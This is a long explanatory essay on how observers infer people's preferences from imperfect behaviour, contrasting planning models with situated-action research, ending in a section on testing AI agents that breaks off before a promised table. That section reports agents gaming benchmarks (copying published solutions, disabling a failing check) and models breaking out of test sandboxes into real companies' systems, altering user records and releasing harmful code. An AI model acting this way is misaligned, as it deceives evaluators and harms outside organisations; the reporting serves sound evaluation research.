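Observers who don't know what biases a person has can at least estimate how reliable she is. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calibrated β by giving a person a known reward function, asking for choices that served it, and picking the β that made those choices most probable. They then used that β to infer unknown reward functions. In simulations with noisy people, this worked much better than using the common default of β = 1, and nearly as well as knowing the true β.

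Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly makes a choice that earns her 3 units less reward than her best option. Under her true reward function, the Boltzmann rule gives this choice a probability of at most exp(−3β), which is 0.74 at β = 0.1, 0.05 at β = 1 and about 0.0001 at β = 3. An observer who assumes a high β can therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after one mistake. Assuming a low β slows learning, but if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function remains among those that best explain her choices.

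Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β improved inference about short-sighted people and about those who attend mainly to the most intense part of an experience, but not about optimists. The best-fitting β for a short-sighted person was about the same under different reward functions, so a value from the calibration tasks carried over to new tasks, but the best-fitting β for an optimist varied more. Even where fitting β helped, inference was often much worse than with the correct model of the bias.

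The Boltzmann rule looks better here than in Chan and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because of β. They fixed it at 10, which assumes a fairly reliable person, so some of the damage they found may have come from placing too much confidence in that person's choices. If so, a lower β would reduce the damage, but the model of the person's errors would still be wrong.

The value of β also affects which questions an observer should ask. Jeon and colleagues found it better to start with demonstrations, but their simulated people made no errors. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the person was very noisy. Someone giving a demonstration chooses among every possible path. Many of those paths reveal little about her goals, and a comparison can leave them out.

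They then tried the method on seven real people, who controlled an agent on a slippery grid and also compared pairs of paths. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult. It made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the system could choose which kind of question to ask. Seven people are too few to show how well these results generalize beyond the grid.

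### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a wrong model of behaviour still leads to the right conclusion. They imagined an observer with unlimited data who finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the model were correct. They then compared this reward function with the true one by two standards. The weaker standard requires both to have the same best policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. The stronger one requires both to give the same ranking of all policies.

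They studied three models. The first assumes that people always take a best action, and the second is the Boltzmann rule. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people seek reward but also place some weight on keeping their actions random.

| Observer's model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
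| Boltzmann rule | Any that leave the best action the most frequent | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Assuming the Boltzmann rule is therefore much safer than assuming perfection. A person's errors need not follow its exponential formula, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. Systematic errors often break this condition. For example, if Alice walks into the second donut shop every time she passes it, her most frequent action there is the wrong one.

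None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong transition model, which describes what each action leads to. For example, a reward function might include a reward of 9 for entering a room and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.9, the penalty is worth 9 on entry, so the two cancel out and the room has no effect on behaviour. An observer who assumes 0.9 can't tell whether the person's reward function includes this reward and penalty. If the person's rate is really 0.5, the penalty is worth only 5 on entry, so visiting the room brings a net gain of 4. An observer who wrongly includes them may then recommend that she go out of her way to visit the room.

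Skalse and Abate find this result surprising because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely tell afterwards which rate a person used. The result covers almost any natural behavioural model, but it requires the observer to recover the best policies exactly. If the assumed rate is close to the true one, the conclusions will presumably be close too, though Skalse and Abate did not work out how close.

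Ghosal and colleagues' simulations suggest that the practical damage varies with the type of error. Fitting β helped the observer when the simulated people were short-sighted, planning with a wrong discount rate, but not when they were optimists, planning with a wrong transition model. The theorem rules out a guarantee in both cases.

### Building the limits into the planner

A modeller can describe how a person plans with limited time and attention, rather than add noise to a model of perfect planning. In resource-rational analysis, researchers assume that people, like Ortega and Braun's agent, stop thinking when more thought wouldn't improve the decision enough to justify the effort. The resulting models produce errors in particular situations. For example, a chess player may miss a trap six moves deep but almost never give away her queen in one move. The Boltzmann rule makes these mistakes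 equally likely if both lose her the game.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planners who think a little, act, and then think again.

1. It draws a search budget at random, which limits how many possible situations it will examine. Medium budgets are the most likely, because very short plans are of little use and very long ones take too much effort.
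2. It explores situations that seem to lie on a cheap route to the goal. The choice of which to explore is noisy and follows an exponential formula like the Boltzmann rule.
3. When the budget runs out, it adopts a partial plan that leads to the last situation it selected.
4. It follows this plan without further thought until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, and then returns to step 1.

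The randomness here is mainly in what the agent considers, whereas in the Boltzmann rule it is in the final choice of action. The fourth step resembles Bratman's account of intention.

The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person's actions go past the plan's end, and it gives more weight to hypotheses that match those actions. This saves computation because the observer does not have to work out a complete plan for every possible goal in advance.

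In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door because that brings it closer to the gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first. The gem is now out of reach. The wasted key is strong evidence that the agent wanted the blue gem, but an observer who assumes that people only pursue goals they can achieve would rule that goal out. The researchers' method infers the right goal. They report that it was more accurate than a Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method across several kinds of puzzle, often with far less computation.

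*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) combines a newer version of this planner with a way to propose goals during observation. For example, when an agent in a game with lettered blocks puts i on top of n, the observer adds "pink" to its list of words the agent may be spelling. This addresses a weakness of Baker and colleagues' approach, which requires the observer to have a complete list of goals from the start.

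People also differ in how much they think. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats the amount of computation a person does as an unknown and infers it together with the person's goal. This method did as well as or better than Boltzmann models at inferring people's goals from their routes, working out what speakers meant, and predicting moves in human chess games. The inferred budgets correlated with measures of players' skill and of task difficulty, which suggests that they describe something real about the players and don't just absorb errors in the model.

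Laidlaw and Dragan model the consistency of a person's planning rather than the planning process itself. In their model, a person chooses a whole policy, and the probability of each policy π is proportional to exp(β·J(π)), where J(π) is its expected total reward. The observer can therefore infer the commuter's policy from her first four walks and predict that she will take the long route on the fifth day.

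Laidlaw and Dragan tested predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann rule predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of people in the same kitchen, although it learned about each player only from a game lasting less than three minutes. The researchers supplied the reward function for both the Boltzmann rule and the policy model. They expect better predictions to lead to better inferences about what people want, but have left testing this to future work.

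### Whether a flexible model can still recover preferences

With each of these models, an observer can explain an action in more ways. A person who ignores a distant café may dislike it or may have planned only a few steps ahead. An observer using a model flexible enough to attribute any behaviour to some error would therefore learn nothing about preferences, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

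Choosing one specific bias in advance avoids this problem but may introduce a false assumption. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who wrongly assumes the bias is hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant that believed this might delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

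Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data by training a neural network to turn a map and a reward function into behaviour. They used 8,000 examples from simulated people on grids. The simulated people were of six kinds, including naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones, each with and without random noise. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward the person would get if someone planned perfectly for the inferred reward function. They also measured how well each method predicted actions on new grids.

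| How the observer models planning | Share of maximum reward, average of all 12 | Actions predicted correctly, for a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns it with the rewards, starting near perfect planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learns it with the rewards, from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

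The last row supports the objection. The method that assumed nothing about the planner made the best predictions but recovered almost nothing of what people wanted. It also scored 2.6% for each of the 12 simulated people, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with any of them. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has found someone's preferences.

The method in the row above it avoids this failure by changing only the starting point. The network was first trained to imitate a perfect planner, which raised the score from 2.6% to 86.4% and still left it free to learn how people depart from perfect planning. The planners of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more restricted, because they may fail to reach a goal but always search towards it. They therefore can't represent someone who skilfully pursues the opposite of what she wants.

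Learning the planner also introduced error, because the neural network only approximated planning. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planning method that assumed near-perfect choice achieved 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact method also scored above 96% for naive, sophisticated, overconfident and underconfident people, as long as their choices contained no random noise. Its score fell to 8.7% when the person's only errors were random.

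Those high scores seem to conflict with Chan and colleagues' finding that ignoring a person's bias can be worse than ignoring their behaviour. The two studies' different measures probably explain part of the conflict. On Shah and colleagues' grids, an assistant could do well just by finding the best square, and a biased person who eventually reaches that square shows where it is. Chan and colleagues scored the probability assigned to the person's exact reward function, which also depends on how much the person values everything else. An observer who needs to know what the person would give up to reach the best square has to model their biases more carefully.

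The method with the highest average score in the table was given information about what people wanted in 7,000 of the tasks. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration also requires knowing what people want, and they acknowledge that it assumes a researcher can get someone to adopt a given reward function. Both methods also assume that people err in the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may rely on different shortcuts in different kinds of task.

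## Where the puzzle-solving model misdescribes human action

Most of the models so far describe people in mazes, on grids or behind locked doors, searching for a route from a given start to a given goal using known moves. The puzzle-solving model treats action in general as this kind of search. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped found both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, set out the model in a 1972 book.

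In the puzzle-solving model, a person begins in a start state, which is how things stand at the outset. She has a set of moves, each of which turns one state into another, and a goal test for telling whether a state counts as success. She solves the problem by finding a sequence of moves from the start state to a state that passes the test.

There are usually far too many sequences of moves to try them all. In Newell and Simon's account, the person instead looks for the most important difference between the present state and the goal, and picks a move that would reduce it. If something blocks that move, removing the obstacle becomes her new goal. Aristotle's man who needs a coat reasons backward from the coat in much the same way.

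The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows the whole procedure. It has three pegs, and three discs start stacked on peg A, with the largest, disc 3, at the bottom. The solver has to move them all to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. She treats the largest disc not yet on C as the most important difference, because once it is in place she never has to move it again.

| Move | Largest disc not on C | Largest disc in its way | What she does |
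|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disc 3 | Disc 2, which is under disc 1 | Moves disc 1 from A to C |
| 2 | Disc 3 | Disc 2 | Moves disc 2 from A to B |
| 3 | Disc 3 | Disc 1 | Moves disc 1 from C to B |
| 4 | Disc 3 | None | Moves disc 3 from A to C |
| 5 | Disc 2 | Disc 1 | Moves disc 1 from B to A |
| 6 | Disc 2 | None | Moves disc 2 from B to C |
| 7 | Disc 1 | None | Moves disc 1 from A to C |

The third move takes disc 1 off peg C, where it has to finish. A solver who measured progress by counting the discs on C would not make this move, so the method works only if she ranks the differences correctly. The puzzle takes at least seven moves. To move the largest of n discs, she has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way and later put them back on top, so the minimum number of moves is M(n) = 2·M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 1, 3 and 7 for one, two and three discs.

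The puzzle meets four conditions that practical action often doesn't. The solver has a fixed goal before she starts, and she can list every possible move. The discs stay where they are while she thinks, and she can see whether she has finished.

### Ill-structured problems

Simon knew that few problems outside the laboratory look like this. In a 1973 paper, he called a problem well-structured if, among other things, the solver has a definite test for a solution, can represent every state she might reach, and knows accurately what her moves will do. Problems that don't meet all the conditions are ill-structured. He thought the boundary between the two was vague, and his main example of an ill-structured problem was an architect designing a house.

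The architect starts with no test for what makes a good house, and nobody could list all the materials and layouts she might use. According to Simon, she copes by breaking the job into parts, such as the floor plan or the heating, that are each small enough to search. Working on one part reminds her of requirements she had not thought of, and the client adds others after seeing a sketch. At any moment she is solving a fairly well-structured problem, although the problem as a whole keeps changing. Simon suspected that people put much of their effort into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

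In 1986, the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the engineer Fernando Flores wrote that an observer can describe a manager as choosing among alternatives, but that the observer has created those alternatives by dividing up a situation that the manager never saw in those terms. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) called this argument a misrepresentation, because symbolic programs can revise their own description of a problem as they work.

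Their answer protects the model but makes it harder to test. If the solver may redefine her goal and her moves along the way, an observer can nearly always find some problem to which her behaviour was a sensible solution. Shah and colleagues had the same difficulty when they let a neural network learn from scratch how people plan. To make a prediction that could turn out wrong, the observer needs evidence of how the solver has framed the problem, obtained before she acts or from something other than the action itself.

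### Two users and a photocopier

Unlike the architect, who finds out what her client thinks of the sketch, the people studied by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman could not tell whether they were succeeding. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) examined a large Xerox photocopier with a computer-based "expert help system" that displayed instructions. Its designers had assumed that a user's actions reflect an underlying plan, and that the machine could infer this plan from the job the user wanted done, detect how far the user had got, and show the next step.

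Suchman filmed pairs of people using the machine for the first time. They talked to each other as they worked, so she could hear how they interpreted each instruction. In her transcripts, she separated what the machine could detect, such as a pressed button, from everything else the users said and did. She also listed what the machine displayed alongside the designers' reasons for displaying it.

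Much of the trouble came from how little the machine could detect. Sometimes the users made a mistake that it could not detect, so it displayed an instruction that made sense to them but led them further astray. At other times they had done nothing wrong but took a normal response as a sign of failure. A repeated instruction was especially hard to interpret because it could mean either that they should do the same with the next page or that their last attempt had not worked. *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv* (Svein, 2023), a set of Norwegian course notes on Suchman's book, describes two office workers who grew steadily more desperate as the display sent them through one loop after another.

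These users had the goal of getting their copies from the start, but they lacked a usable goal test and often did not know which moves they had. Suchman followed a few cases closely and did not estimate how often such breakdowns happen. Her cases are enough to show that a designer can't work out what users are doing from a stored plan and a few sensor readings, but not that the users had no plans of their own.

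She argues more broadly that a plan is one of the resources people use when they act, and that it no more controls the action than a map controls the traveller who consults it. Her reason is that people state plans vaguely in advance, because they cannot foresee the circumstances, and leave out whatever they improvised when they describe the action afterwards. She also holds that people often discover what they want only once they have begun, which is a more general version of Simon's point about the architect.

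Suchman introduces this view by contrasting two navigators, an example she takes from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. The European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets out with only an objective and steers by the wind, waves and stars. He can point towards his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. In her view, all action is fundamentally like his, however carefully people plan it.

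The example supports less than that. The Trukese navigator has a fixed goal, and he can point at an island below the horizon, so he must be keeping track of where it is. Later anthropologists, including Edwin Hutchins, described Micronesian navigators as using memorised star courses and tracking their progress against a reference island. The Trukese navigator does not decide his sequence of moves in advance, but the puzzle-solving model never required that, since the solver in the table also chooses each move after looking at the pegs.

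### The same sum in the market and at school

Research on everyday arithmetic shows that a person who can solve a problem in one setting can't always solve it in another. The puzzle-solving model would lead us to expect otherwise, because it defines a problem only by its start, its moves and its goal.

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Jean Lave and her colleagues followed shoppers round supermarkets in California and later gave them an arithmetic test. The shoppers got 98% of their calculations right in the shop and averaged 59% on the test. Part of the gap may arise because a shopper can drop an awkward price comparison and choose the packet that fits in her cupboard, while someone taking a test has to answer the question on the page. The puzzle-solving model rules out changing the problem in this way because it treats the goal as fixed.

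People also find moves that an arithmetic book wouldn't list. Vera and Simon retell a case from Lave and her colleagues in which a cook needed three quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. The cook measured out half a cup, spread it into a circle and cut away a quarter. This gave the right amount without the cook having to multiply the fractions to get three eighths.

*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such skills carry over, with far larger samples and better controls. The first sample was 201 children who sold goods in the markets of Kolkata. Researchers posing as customers asked for odd quantities of two goods, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child had to work out the total, here 37 rupees, and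 then the change from a 200-rupee note. In each of three such purchases, at least 95% of the children were right by their second try, mostly without paper.

The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the same children a standard school test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, and 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another. Only 3% solved a similar division problem when they heard it read aloud, so reading was not the obstacle.

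In Delhi, the researchers also surveyed children who went to school but had no experience of selling. These pupils did better on the school test and worse in a pretend market.

| Task | Market children | School pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Written division, paper allowed | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Story about a boy buying two vegetables, no paper | 36% | 1% |

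Banerjee and colleagues wrote the story about the boy to be familiar to both groups, since pupils meet word problems in class and market children do such sums all day. The researchers also tested several other explanations. Paying children for correct answers made no detectable difference to either group. Putting market children at ease lowered the stress they reported but did not improve their subtraction.

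The children's methods are the most likely explanation. To find 11 × 43, many market children would work out 10 × 43 and add another 43. Some pupils calculated 24 × 8 by adding a column of eight 24s, which took so long that they lost track when a problem had several steps. When market children were given an arithmetic problem with no context, they tended to use school procedures that they had never mastered. A hint to use rounding, or to imagine the problem as a purchase, did not help them.

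Nobody assigned the children to work in markets, so the market children and the pupils differ in more than selling experience. For example, the pupils were on average a full grade ahead. But differences between the groups cannot explain why the same market child gets a sum right with a customer and gets an easier one wrong on paper.

This refutes any version of the model in which a task's formal structure determines how people solve it, but Newell and Simon did not hold that version. They distinguished a task from the way a person represents it, and in the 1980s Simon and his colleagues found that people took up to 16 times as long to solve some disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi as others. The model is consistent with the Indian children's results if each group represents the sum differently and has different moves for it. But a researcher could not have predicted from the model alone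 that a market child would not use her market methods on a bare sum. The researcher would also need to know which cues lead people to use which methods.

### Decisions at a fire

A fire grows while the officer in charge thinks about it. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents and identified 156 points at which a commander had made a decision. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, the commander had recognised a familiar kind of situation and immediately known the usual response.

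Klein called this recognition-primed decision. What the commander takes the situation to be gives him cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical response. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the response. If he foresees no serious problem, he acts. Otherwise, he adjusts the response or moves on to the next one that occurs to him.

In one of Klein's cases, a rescue team found a woman lying across the metal supports of a road sign below a bridge. The officer in charge thought of a harness, imagined fitting it, and saw that his men would have to lift her into a dangerous position. A strap had the same drawback. He then thought of a belt that firefighters wear on ladders, imagined buckling it round her where she lay, and gave the order. He considered three options but never weighed one against another. He also failed to foresee that the belt would be too big for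 her. She slipped out of it, and firefighters on a ladder just below caught her.

These results come from interviews after the event, and a commander may have forgotten an option that he dismissed in a second. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a decision rule that compares all the options, such as the Boltzmann rule.

Klein's findings do less damage to Simon's own theory. Simon had argued since the 1950s that people take the first option that is good enough, and he explained the quick judgement of chess masters as recognition of familiar patterns. Klein's findings about commanders refute the claim that experts find their actions by searching. Once the commanders recognise a situation, they have mostly decided what to do, and the imagined trial resembles a very short search that serves mainly as a check. Novices, and experts in unfamiliar situations, recognise less and may still have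 to search.

### Vera and Simon's reply

By the early 1990s, several researchers had concluded from such evidence that cognitive science needed a new foundation. Their views, known as situated action, varied, but many held that people deal with everyday surroundings directly, without internal representations or plans, and that theories built on symbols could not explain how they do this. Vera and Simon replied that symbolic programs can produce situated action and that some had already done so.

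Vera and Simon define a symbol as a pattern that stands for something and that a system can compare with other patterns and use to act. A driver who follows a bend without thinking still uses symbols in this sense. Her visual system converts the light on her retina into a pattern that stands for a road curving left, which triggers another pattern that stands for turning left. She is not aware of these steps, but Vera and Simon point out that a lack of awareness is not evidence that a representation is missing.

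Their best argument compares two programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi. The first works from memory, keeping a list of unfinished goals, such as moving the top two discs out of the way, and never looking at the pegs. The second keeps no list. At each step it looks for the largest disc not yet on the goal peg and the largest disc blocking it, as the solver in the table does. It has no plan and no stored picture of the puzzle, so it meets the usual criteria for situated action, yet it consists entirely of symbolic rules.

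Vera and Simon make the same case about two systems that the other side had built. Pengi, by Philip Agre and David Chapman, plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. It has no map or plan and labels things by their current role, such as "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me". Agre and Chapman did not regard these labels as symbols in the traditional sense, because one label can apply to different bees at different times. Vera and Simon reply that pronouns like "she" work the same way, and nobody would deny that words are symbols. Rodney Brooks's office robots use sonar readings to steer around obstacles, and Vera and Simon count those readings as symbols too.

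Vera and Simon dispute Suchman's account of how plans guide action. Suchman wrote that you may plan a canoe's course through rapids, but that once you are among the currents "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill. Vera and Simon answer that an expert plans a rough path, deals with rocks as they come, and then returns to the path. In their view, the plan helps mainly by reducing the number of emergencies. They describe most plans as strategies in which each action depends on what the person sees at the time. Like Bratman's plans, these strategies leave the details open.

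Both sides argue from anecdote about whether a canoeist's plan still guides her after she is forced off course, but a researcher could film canoeists to settle the question. Suppose a rock forces a canoeist to one side, where another channel is now slightly easier than the one she had planned to take. She would often go back to the planned channel if her plan still guided her, but would take the easier one if she had abandoned it.

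Suchman (1993) replied to Vera and Simon in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. Her earlier writing was less extreme than the position they attacked. In her thesis, she counts plans among the circumstances that people use when they act. In a passage of her 1987 book that Svein quotes, she describes purposeful action as an interaction between a representation and the details of the surroundings. Vera and Simon would accept most of that. They concede in a footnote that she allows plans to set the initial conditions for action, though they call her discussion contradictory.

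Vera and Simon still have a real disagreement with Suchman about instructions. Suchman holds that an instruction never fully specifies the action, so people following it have to work out what it means in their situation, as the photocopier's users did. A program with rules for recognising a disc or a bee avoids this difficulty because the programmer has already decided what counts as one. Vera and Simon accept that this kind of perception is complex and that programmers had reproduced it only with great difficulty. They treat it as unfinished work within their theory, whereas for Suchman it is what needs explaining.

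In another reply titled *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) accuses Vera and Simon of making a category error by treating the processes in a nervous system as similar in kind to the symbols that people write and read. Researchers who study situated cognition reject that hypothesis. The charge is hard to settle because Vera and Simon define symbols broadly enough to include the activation of a neuron, which makes it difficult to think of any behaviour that would count as evidence against symbols. They show that symbolic programs can act without plans, but this does not establish that people do it in the same way.

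### What the situation alone does not predict

People rely heavily on what they can see. Vera and Simon report that of 100 coffee-making errors that Jill Larkin recorded, 70 occurred because the person could not see something they needed to know, such as whether the pot was already full. Someone with a complete and current mental model of the kitchen would not have made these errors.

An account based only on the situation has trouble explaining the skills people carry from one setting to another. When Banerjee and colleagues described made-up purchases with unfamiliar goods and prices to the Kolkata children, 52% of the answers were still correct. In Delhi, where the researchers changed one feature at a time, the market children's accuracy fell gradually.

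| Made-up purchase | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Their own goods at their own price | 96% |
| Their own goods at a new price | 88% |
| Two goods | 69% |
| Two goods priced in an unfamiliar way | 61% |

The children seem to have learned methods that work across purchases in general. They could still use their skill without the customer and the vegetables, so it did not depend wholly on the market stall, but it did not carry over to the school test as general knowledge of arithmetic should have. The methods become harder to use as a problem requires more steps and more new information.

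Proponents of situated action often describe becoming skilled as ceasing to represent one's tools and simply using them. This fits driving, but people who practise the Tower of Hanoi tend to rely more on representations as they improve. According to Vera and Simon, many beginners choose each move by looking at the pegs, and with experience they start to plan the movement of whole stacks. Others discover a rhythm in the order of the discs, which for three discs is 1 2 1 3 1 2 1, and no longer need to study the arrangement.

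Acting towards a distant goal also takes more than responding to what is in view. Navlab, a self-driving vehicle from around 1990, could follow a road using a neural network that had learned from a human driver's steering. The network could not choose turns based on the destination, so the engineers added a map and a route planner. A person driving home has the same need, because she cannot work out which way home is from the junction alone.

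Suchman draws on ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life. Svein notes that ethnomethodology does not claim to be a predictive science, because it holds that people come to understand actions mainly by reflecting on them afterwards. That may be acceptable to a sociologist, but an observer who wants to know what someone will do next needs a predictive model.

An observer can often find out how much someone depends on a plan by interfering with the task. Three people can solve the Tower of Hanoi with the same seven moves, one by looking at the pegs, one by following a stored plan and one by keeping to the rhythm of the moves. If the observer covers the pegs, only the person who relies on looking has to stop. If the observer instead shifts a disc while nobody is watching, that person carries on from the new arrangement, while the other two go wrong.

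## What test tasks leave out of an AI agent's situation

Evaluators usually test AI agents on tasks that meet the conditions of the puzzle-solving model. Test designers fix the goal before the agent starts, give it an isolated copy of a computer system to work in, and write a program that scores the result. Deployed work seldom meets these conditions. A manager who asks an agent to speed up the company's website may want several things that she hasn't mentioned. Her colleagues keep changing the site while the agent works, and someone has to judge whether the result is good enough.

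These differences affect what a test score means. They can also affect what the agent does, because an agent that takes its situation for a test or a game may do things it would not do if it took the situation for real work.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has compared automatic scores with expert judgement of the same code. In 2025, it gave 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The agent's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks. Reviewers also judged the code by the standards of a maintainer, someone who decides which proposed changes a project accepts, and found none of it ready to use as it stood. Even the code that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes' more work.

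In 2026, METR asked four maintainers to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of past software problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. They were inconsistent, approving only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, but METR's estimate allows for this. The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors revise their work after a review, so the study doesn't show what the agents could have done with feedback. It does show that the tests left out much of what the maintainers wanted, and maintainers may notice some requirements only when they see a change that breaks them.

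In research, even less of the goal is written down. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they suggest that an agent can complete every step of a project and still miss what would make the answer valuable.

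An automatic score can also credit an agent with work it did not do. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of past tests for such cases. One test, Cybench, consists of 40 security puzzles from old competitions, where the solver must recover a hidden piece of text. Competitors had published solutions to many of them. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by looking up a solution online, and one in which o3, an older OpenAI model, did the same.

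In a test on known software flaws, agents from several model families produced the effect the scorer checked for without exploiting the assigned flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that clearly would not have fixed the problem in real use. In one, it disabled the failing check. Successful cheating was fairly rare, but failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked for guessing hidden text on Cybench had tried it at least once, and none had guessed right.

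CAISI calls these cases cheating because they defeat the purpose of the test. Outside a test, looking up how someone else solved a problem is often sensible. A company that has lost access to its own files would be glad if an agent found a published way to recover them. The lookup is wrong in a test because the evaluator wants to measure a skill. The agent may not know that or may not care, and the automatic score does not show which.

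### What failure on a puzzle shows

Low scores can mislead as well. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested language models on four kinds of puzzle, each made steadily harder. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around ten discs. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models' apparent reasoning had a basic limit.

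Critics answered that the experiment measured something else. The models had to write out every move, and the puzzle takes at least 1,023 moves with ten discs and 32,767 with fifteen. At five word fragments per move, the fifteen-disc solution would take more than 160,000 fragments, but the models could write at most 64,000. Alex Lawsen, in a reply he later said had begun as a joke, pointed out that some larger versions of another puzzle had no solution, so the models could not have passed them. He also reported that models could write a short program that printed the moves for fifteen discs.

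The limit on length explains the failures at fifteen discs but not those at ten, where the answer needs only about 5,000 fragments. Slips could explain some of the failures at ten. A solver who knows the method perfectly but gets one move in 100 wrong will complete seven discs, which take 127 moves, 28% of the time, and ten discs almost never. If she gets one move in 1,000 wrong, she will complete ten discs 36% of the time. A sudden collapse in accuracy could therefore come from a small, constant error rate as well as from the lack of a method. Slips don't explain as well why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. The models may have given up on a long and tedious list, as a person might.

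The dispute was about whether failing to carry out a method by hand shows that a solver cannot reason. Current agents seldom have to work by hand because they can write and run programs. They can also work on a task for much longer than the 2025 models could. In one of the 2026 incidents described below, an agent took 1,881 actions toward a single goal. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its model Fable 5.2 completed, largely on its own, a 2003 physics calculation that had been too laborious to finish. Anyone who inferred from the puzzles that such models could not sustain long work would have been wrong, though neither case shows that a model could now list 1,023 moves without a mistake.

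### Three responses to a real system

An agent may take its situation to be a test, a game or real work, and this reading matters most when it is wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

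Each test was an exercise like those in Cybench, set in a fictional company. The prompt told the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access, and did not limit where it could search for the hidden text. A configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. Three models reached the internet and responded differently to signs that what they had found was real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning described the company's website and users as real. It carried on, copying users' records and altering some of them.
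- Claude Mythos 5 considered releasing harmful code into a public software library. It noted that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took for an invented date. It released the code, and 15 outside systems ran it.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target and went looking for it elsewhere. It broke into an outside company's system, eventually recognised that the company was real, and stopped.

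In its first account, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models had been given false information and seemed to have acted on it. The company noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

In September, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and during the run it broke into an outsider's system. The agent had no working way to tell anyone that the task had become impossible,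 as a person usually can.

### Rerunning the incidents with changes

For the September assessment, Anthropic cut off the record of each of the first three incidents at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen or thought, and had the model continue from there many times. To do the same with the woman who walks to café B, an observer would have to send her out again with the same memories and a different street. The table gives the share of reruns in which each model continued what it had been doing.

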